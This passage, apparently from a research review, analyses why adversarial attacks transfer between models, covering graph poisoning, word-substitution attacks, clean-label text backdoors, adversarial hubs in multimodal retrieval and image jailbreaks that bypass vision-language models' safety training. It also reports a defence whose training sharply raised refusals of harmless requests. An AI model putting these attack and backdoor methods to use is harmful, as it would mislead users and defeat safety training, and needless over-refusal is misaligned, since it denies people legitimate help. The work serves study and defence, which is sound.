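Scarce evidence only partly explains why these attacks work. On sparse graphs, well-chosen deletions did much more harm than random ones nearby, so the choice of edit still matters. Scarce evidence also can't explain why a model fails when other facts in the graph still support the right answer.

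Deleting a fact from a graph may leave too little information to determine the right answer. Suppose Chileans speak Spanish in one world and Portuguese in another, and an attacker deletes the language from a graph of each. If the two graphs are then identical, no method that reads only the graph can answer correctly in both worlds. Better training can't fix this, but a second source of information can. An adversarial picture of a panda, by contrast, still contains everything a person needs to recognise the panda, so the classifier's mistake needs an explanation other than missing information.

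A poisoning attack can succeed even when training works as intended. If someone adds false facts that imply Karl's affiliation with Bob, a link-prediction model that has learned them should rank Bob higher. A model that learned its data less well might be less affected. Unlike an evasion attack that preserves the correct answer, which would never make an ideal classifier fail, a consistent set of false facts would mislead even an ideal learner that had no other source of information.

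Nakkiran describes a case where the two kinds of attack share a cause. In the fixed-rule experiment, a network learned to recognise normal images by training on images perturbed towards the next class and labelled with that class. The same reasoning implies that if the attacker keeps the correct labels instead, the network will learn to answer one class too low, calling cats birds and dogs deer. Nakkiran infers from the published accuracy that it would do so 43.7% of the time, even though the training images and their labels would look correct to a person.

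This poisoning exploits the same fragile patterns as evasion. But it requires a change to every training image, and it relies on patterns that people can't see, whereas people can read the false claim in a false triple. So evasion and poisoning don't always have different causes. It matters more whether the altered data still contain enough information to support the right answer.

The table lists what each cause predicts if it accounts for most of the failures in a given setting.

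| Proposed cause | Images | Text | Several languages | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity | Many tiny changes work, one pixel does little | Gradients find good swaps, but single swaps are weak | Shifts carry over where vectors are well aligned | Gradients find good links, but two links do little |
| Fragile predictive patterns | New networks can learn from perturbed images | Removing shortcuts such as shared words causes errors | Attacks carry over where languages share cues | Edits to facts behind a learned rule do the most harm |
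| Concentration of measure | Most images lie near an error | Longer texts need a smaller share of changes | Little difference between languages | No reason to expect success with two or three links |
| Hubness | Little effect with few labels | Affects search by similarity more than classification | Wrong word matches collect on a few words | Wrong matches collect on a few entities |
| Superposition | Fewer overlaps between features reduce damage | Larger embeddings reduce damage | Attacks carry over where features have similar layouts | Larger embeddings reduce damage, and unrelated entities suffer |
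| Few neighbours or facts | Little effect, since pixels are many | Short texts are more exposed | No specific prediction | Entities with few links are the most exposed |
| Missing information | People fail too | People fail too | All languages that use the same source fail | Every method fails without a second source |
| Faithful learning of false data | Better training doesn't help | Better training doesn't help | False lessons spread where languages share representations | Models that learn the false facts best suffer most |

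## Experiments on transfer between models and modalities

If a perturbation computed on one model (the source) also works on another (the target), but random changes of the same size don't, the two models share something that the perturbation exploits. If the attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each model, the failures show only that each model is vulnerable.

An attack may transfer between two models only because both contain a copy of the same image encoder. Transfer between separately trained models is better evidence of a common cause. A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the attacker may have picked a perturbation that works only on the source model, as Nakkiran did on purpose, when other perturbations would have transferred.

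Transfer results also depend on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. With ten labels, errors spread evenly over the wrong ones would hit the chosen label one time in nine. Targeted transfer is therefore stronger evidence than untargeted transfer that the models share a weakness, but a failure to transfer is weaker evidence against a shared weakness when the attack is targeted.

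### Image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that some digits perturbed to fool one network also fooled another, at rates that depended on the source network. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for a geometric reason in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They estimated that the perturbations that fool a model span about 25 dimensions, and argued that the directions that fool two models are more likely to overlap when each model has many of them. Two randomly chosen 25-dimensional subspaces in a space of 784 pixel values almost certainly share no direction, so any overlap must come from what the models learned.

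They also compared the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes, and found them close together in both harmful and harmless directions. If the source model changes its label after a step of 0.10 and the target after 0.12, a step of 0.11 fools only the source, but a step of 0.15 fools both.

Decision boundaries that lie close together in different networks fit the theory that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. They also fit the linearity argument, if the networks approximate similar linear functions. They are evidence against the view that most perturbations work only because of accidents in one network's weights. But Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases in which perturbations do not transfer.

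In a more demanding test, reported in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. They then computed a single perturbation to make 20 images of one class receive a chosen wrong label. The perturbation worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they had not attacked. However, the perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, the largest budget would let the attacker replace the whole image, so it would be unsurprising that every network changed its answer.

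### Text classifiers

Word substitutions transfer less reliably. BERT's accuracy hardly fell on the film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make substitutions more transferable by using several surrogate models. It combines their confidence scores under many different weightings, uses the results to find important words, and keeps the candidates expected to transfer best.

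Recent evidence for transfer can be very thin. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) reports transfer between architectures from three short texts with synonym substitutions. BERT labelled all three positive with 75% to 90% confidence, and ELECTRA, another language model, did so with 50% to 53%. DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, was not fooled by any of them, though it should have been an easier target than ELECTRA if similarity between models governed this kind of transfer.

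Surrogates are more dependable for choosing which training texts to poison. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes an attack that plants a hidden trigger without changing any labels. Texts selected with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT worked well against all three models, while those selected with an LSTM, an older design, were generally less effective, especially on IMDB reviews. The attacked models were trained on the poisoned texts, however, so the result doesn't show that they share errors on ordinary sentences.

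In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) report that altered prompts from other models bypassed the safety training of an undefended Mistral language model in 36% of cases.

The weak transfer of word substitutions suggests that many of them exploit errors specific to one model. Transfer is stronger between related language models, which could be due to shared shortcuts, shared architecture or shared pre-training data. These experiments don't separate the three.

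### Node classifiers

A change to a graph can transfer almost perfectly when the networks process the graph in similar ways. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents an attack on the features of nodes, the numbers that describe each one, and leaves the links alone. The perturbation has two factors:

$$\Delta X \propto \left(\tilde{D}^{1/2} \mathbf{1}\right) \mathbf{w}_1^\top$$

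Every node's features shift in the direction $\mathbf{w}_1$, which comes from the source network's weights. The size of the shift is proportional to the square root of the node's number of links, including its link to itself.

This pattern passes through a GCN's averaging step unchanged. In the Californian example, each town has two links and the county has three, so the shifts are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for a town and $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for the county. Kipf and Welling's rule multiplies a town's own value by 1/2 and the county's by $1/\sqrt{6}$:

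$$\frac{1.41}{2} + \frac{1.73}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.71 + 0.71 \approx 1.41$$

The same holds for the county and any other graph. Averaging would shrink many random shifts because neighbours' shifts partly cancel, but it preserves this shift through any number of layers.

On Cora-ML, a citation network, the attack lowered the accuracy of the source GCN by 57.4 percentage points and that of other architectures by 56.0 to 58.3, or 97.5% to 101.6% of the effect on the source. On graphs with binary features, the networks did not share the direction $\mathbf{w}_1$, and only 21% to 69% of the effect carried over. The near-complete transfer on Cora-ML therefore depends on networks learning the same direction from the same data, as the theory of fragile patterns would predict. The way small shifts add up fits the linearity argument better. Having few neighbours can't be the main cause here, since the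 attack makes its largest changes to nodes with many links.

This experiment did not test changed links, which are harder to transfer because each one is either present or absent. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) notes that many graph attacks use a GCN as their surrogate. These include Nettack, which can change both links and features, and the benchmark's own version of PGD. Their results against other networks are therefore transfer results. But some common targets, such as GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD, are GCNs with a defence added, so success against them shows transfer only between closely related models.

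*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) tests networks that differ more. The attack takes effect when a network "unlearns" part of its training data, for example after a deletion request. Perturbations computed on a two-layer GCN did about as much harm to SGC, a simplified GCN, and even more to GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GAT's accuracy on the Cora citation network fell almost to chance. The paper attributes this to a basic weakness in how these networks pass information between nodes. However, a perturbation tuned to the GCN would normally harm the GCN most, so GAT may simply be more fragile under this kind of unlearning.

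*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) finds that hidden triggers planted in a graph model under one training method often fail to transfer to another. It attributes this partly to triggers that depend too heavily on the training method, and proposes triggers designed to work with several methods.

### Pictures moved next to the wrong words

A joint embedding places several modalities, such as pictures, text and sound, in one vector space. Its encoders learn from matching pairs, so a picture of a dog should land near the words "a photo of a dog". A program can then label a picture by finding the nearest text.

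Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, used PGD to move pictures and sounds next to unrelated text. If $\theta_I$ and $\theta_T$ are the image and text encoders and $y_t$ is the attacker's text, the attack minimises

$$L = 1 - \cos\left(\theta_I(x + \delta),\, \theta_T(y_t)\right)$$

The experiment used 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label. In ImageBind, which covers six modalities, a photograph and its correct label had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, so an attacker could easily make a wrong label match more closely. Changing each colour value by at most 1 step out of 255 raised the similarity to the wrong label from 0.09 to 0.57, and 93% of the photographs received that label. Allowing changes of up to 16 steps raised the similarity to 0.96, and the attack always succeeded.

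The attack also works across modalities. When another program generated images from the altered embeddings, an image classifier gave 64% of them the attacker's label. The attack carries over because every later program receives the same corrupted vector. The attacker doesn't turn a pattern of pixels into words, and the experiment doesn't show that the image and text encoders share a weakness.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues then tested whether the altered pictures worked on other encoders. OpenCLIP-ViT uses a transformer, and OpenCLIP-RN50 uses a convolutional network. The table gives the percentage of pictures that received the attacker's label, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

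| Target | From ImageBind | From OpenCLIP-ViT | From OpenCLIP-RN50 | From AudioCLIP | From both OpenCLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 100 | – | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0 | 0 | – | 92 | 100 |
| AudioCLIP | 0 | 1 | 88 | – | 90 |

The attack transferred only between closely related models. ImageBind extends a transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP began as a convolutional one. The table uses a partly trained version of AudioCLIP because the attack did not transfer to the fully trained one. The two OpenCLIP results in the last column are not transfer results, because the attacker used those models to compute the perturbation. Each of the other two targets is related to one of the source models.

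These attacks transfer strongly only between encoders of the same family, although *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes them as strongly transferable between different encoders. If the perturbations mainly used patterns that any model learns from captioned images, some should have transferred between families. None did, which suggests that the perturbations depend on how a particular encoder arranges its features. This fits superposition or errors specific to one network.

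There is weak evidence of transfer to Amazon's commercial Titan embedding, an encoder whose design is unknown. Only 3% of the altered pictures fooled Titan directly. Using them as starting points for a search that queried Titan raised the search's success rate from 30% to 42%, but the test used at most 100 pictures, so some of that gain could be chance.

### One picture for thousands of searches

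An attacker can also place a picture near many texts at once. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, create artificial hubs by moving a picture's embedding towards the average of a set of search queries:

$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\theta_T(q)}{\|\theta_T(q)\|}$$

The attacker computed the average from 100 captions and tested the altered picture on 25,000 captions against 5,000 other pictures. With ImageBind, one altered picture ranked first for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub. The average similarity was 0.311 between a picture and its correct caption, and 0.392 between the altered picture and all captions. The altered picture therefore ranked above many correct pictures without being very close to any caption.

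Searches that used pictures as queries were harder to attack. In ImageBind, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of these queries, probably because pictures are much closer to each other than to text.

The next table shows the percentage of times a hub ranked first when the attacker computed it on the target encoder and when the attacker used the other three encoders instead.

| Encoder | Computed on this encoder | Computed on the other three | Median rank in the second case |
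|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 76.9 | 1 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4 | 76.2 | 1 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 0.2 | 597 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6 | 0.1 | 764 |

OpenCLIP-RN50 is the most vulnerable encoder when the attacker has access to it and the least vulnerable otherwise. Every encoder fails under a perturbation made for it, but perturbations transfer only between ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT. In the other two encoders, the hubs ranked better than a randomly placed picture, which would have a median rank of about 2,500, so they moved in roughly the right direction but not far enough to reach the top ranks.

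The low scores for AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50 are puzzling, because individual altered pictures transferred well between them in the earlier experiment. Each was also among the sources when the other was the target. Creating a hub may require more exact positioning than causing a wrong label does, or the two studies may have used different versions of the encoders.

The attack also had some success on an image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company, which uses a private variant of CLIP. Hubs computed on OpenCLIP-ViT ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. Random placement in a collection of about 200 pictures would give 0.5% and 2.5%. The attack did transfer, but the private model may be closely related to OpenCLIP-ViT.

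One defence against natural hubs lowers the score of any picture that ranks first for many queries in a stored sample, so it directly tests whether hubness explains the attacks' success. The defence cut the share of queries for which the general hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero. For hubs aimed at a single group of related queries, the share fell only from 100% to 95.3%. Hubness therefore explains why one picture can rank first for thousands of unrelated queries, but not why an encoder can place a picture next to any topic an attacker chooses.

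### Pictures that did not transfer

The clearest negative result comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In the common design, an image encoder converts the picture to vectors, a small network called a projector adapts them, and a language model receives them together with the question.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models, including 18 that they had built. They found that images computed to bypass a model's safety training always worked on that model but almost never on another, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. An image computed against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group, and finding it took about as many steps as for one model.

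The next tests used models increasingly similar to the attacked one. The attacked model itself scored about 87.5% on a measure of how often, or how fully, a model gave the unwanted kind of answer.

| Difference between source and target | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Separately built models | Little or no transfer |
| Same starting point, extra training data for the target | Rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
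| Same model after three passes over the data instead of one | About 40%, compared with 30% without an attack |
| Same starting point, projector trained separately first | No transfer |
| Eight close relatives attacked together | Near the maximum, except when the target's projector had trained separately |

The results suggest that the projector is the main obstacle to transfer. Training the projector alone first gives its joint training with the language model a different starting point, which was enough to stop the transfer.

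In the experiments where one altered picture spoiled captions in many languages, the attacks stayed within one model and did not have to produce any particular caption. Here the picture had to steer a different language model towards a particular kind of answer, so the two sets of findings need not conflict. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an efficient attack on the image encoder alone. It works on several models, which so far is evidence of a recurring vulnerability, but the paper leaves transfer between their architectures to future work.

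Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a picture may give the attacker too much freedom. A text of 20 word pieces has roughly $10^{100}$ possible versions, while a picture of 512 × 512 pixels has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. With so many options, an attacker can find a picture that works on eight models but still depends on their peculiarities. This can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations often transfer between image classifiers, which also accept an enormous number of pictures.

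Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that adversarial images that transfer between models are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they mention one contrary report that used a different set-up. Their tests cover only open models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how newer models would respond.

### Shared inputs and private representations

To explain the failures, Gupta and colleagues argue that changes to input data can transfer, while changes to a model's internal vectors usually can't, because each model arranges those vectors differently.

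For example, one network might represent an input as $(2, 1)$ and output the first number, while another represents the same input as $(1, 2)$ and outputs the second. Both output 2. If the two networks agree on every input, any change to the input affects their outputs equally. But adding $(-3, 0)$ to the internal vectors changes the first network's output to −1 and leaves the second's at 2.

Gupta and colleagues extend this to networks whose internal vectors differ by a random rotation in $H$ dimensions. The harm to the target, as a share of the harm to the source, has an average size of about

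$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the target as to harm it. They describe the harm as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but by this formula its average size falls only with the square root of that number, while the chance of a strong transfer falls exponentially.

Their experiments mostly agree. When they perturbed the hidden layers of the ten CIFAR-10 networks instead of the pixels, the changes worked on the attacked networks but rarely on the others. Changes to the internal vectors of language models also failed to transfer, except among 13 versions of one Llama model with slightly different fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between those versions' internal vectors was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for separately developed models.

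For vision-language models, Gupta and colleagues treat text as the real input and a picture as an internal change to the language model. This fits the models' design, although a picture is also an input. If two models use the same unchanged image encoder, an altered picture gives both projectors the same vectors, but each projector converts them differently. Text perturbations computed on two of 16 vision-language models worked on the other 14 at rates from 0% to 100%, often better when the language model was from the same family. Sharing an image encoder made little difference.

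Another experiment skipped the projector and directly perturbed the vectors that it normally passes to the language model. Those perturbations did transfer. The abstract attributes this to similar vectors just after the projector, but the paper's measurements found no pair of models with similar vectors there. The vectors became similar only in the last layer of models that shared a language model. A better interpretation is that the language models respond to the same vectors in similar ways, while the projectors produce different vectors from the same picture.

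The projector can't explain every failure to transfer. Gupta and colleagues cite an independent study by Rando and colleagues, who also found no transfer between Chameleon models, which process pictures and text together from the start. Gupta's team suggests that those models also represent pictures differently, but did not test this.

If this account is right, a failed transfer between vision-language models doesn't show that their weaknesses have different causes. Superposition, for example, could make each model vulnerable in directions that depend on how it arranges its features. But the results count against the idea that these images work mainly through fragile patterns that all the models have learned. They are compatible with concentration of measure, which predicts that each model has errors near its inputs but doesn't predict that models share those errors.

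### Does similarity cause transfer?

Wertheizer and colleagues tested the link between similarity and transfer more broadly. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models by the patterns of similarity among their internal vectors for the same prompts. A score of 1 means that the patterns match. Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change the score, so the two small networks above could have a CKA of 1 even though an internal change to one doesn't affect the other. Gupta and colleagues found language models, developed separately, with a CKA as high as 0.99 and a cosine similarity near zero. CKA therefore doesn't reliably predict whether internal changes will transfer, but it could still predict whether altered prompts will, because rotations don't affect how a model responds to its inputs.

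Within model families, more similar pairs of models shared more successful attacks, with a rank correlation of +0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to share fewer. Three other measures of similarity showed the same reversal, so similarity alone doesn't predict transfer between families. One possible reason for the reversal is that some models are easy to attack from any source. If a family of such models also represents prompts unusually, dissimilar pairs will have high transfer rates.

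Wertheizer and colleagues' defence, AnchorRep, trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a fixed comparison model, the anchor. It also trains the model to refuse those prompts and keep its ordinary behaviour. In tests on five models, at most 1.1% of transferred attacks still succeeded. They take this as support for the view that shared representations let attacks transfer between models.

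The paper's own comparison of settings weakens that conclusion. The table shows results for Mistral with different weights on the part of training that pushes the representations apart.

| Weight on separation | CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts | Successful transferred attacks (%) | Change in refusals of harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.0 | +32.4 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.0 | +76.4 |
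| Chosen setting | 0.28 | 1.1 | +4.1 |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.5 | +49.0 |

The attacks stopped transferring even without separation, when the model remained about twice as similar to the anchor as in the chosen setting. The rest of the training was enough to stop them, apparently by making the model refuse far more requests. In the chosen setting, separation helped limit needless refusals, but this doesn't show that similarity had caused the transfer.

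Wertheizer and colleagues also tried separation alone. At a strength that reduced attack success almost to zero, it also damaged the model's ordinary answers. A model that can't answer harmless questions properly may also fail to carry out an attacker's request, even if it still shares a weakness with the source.
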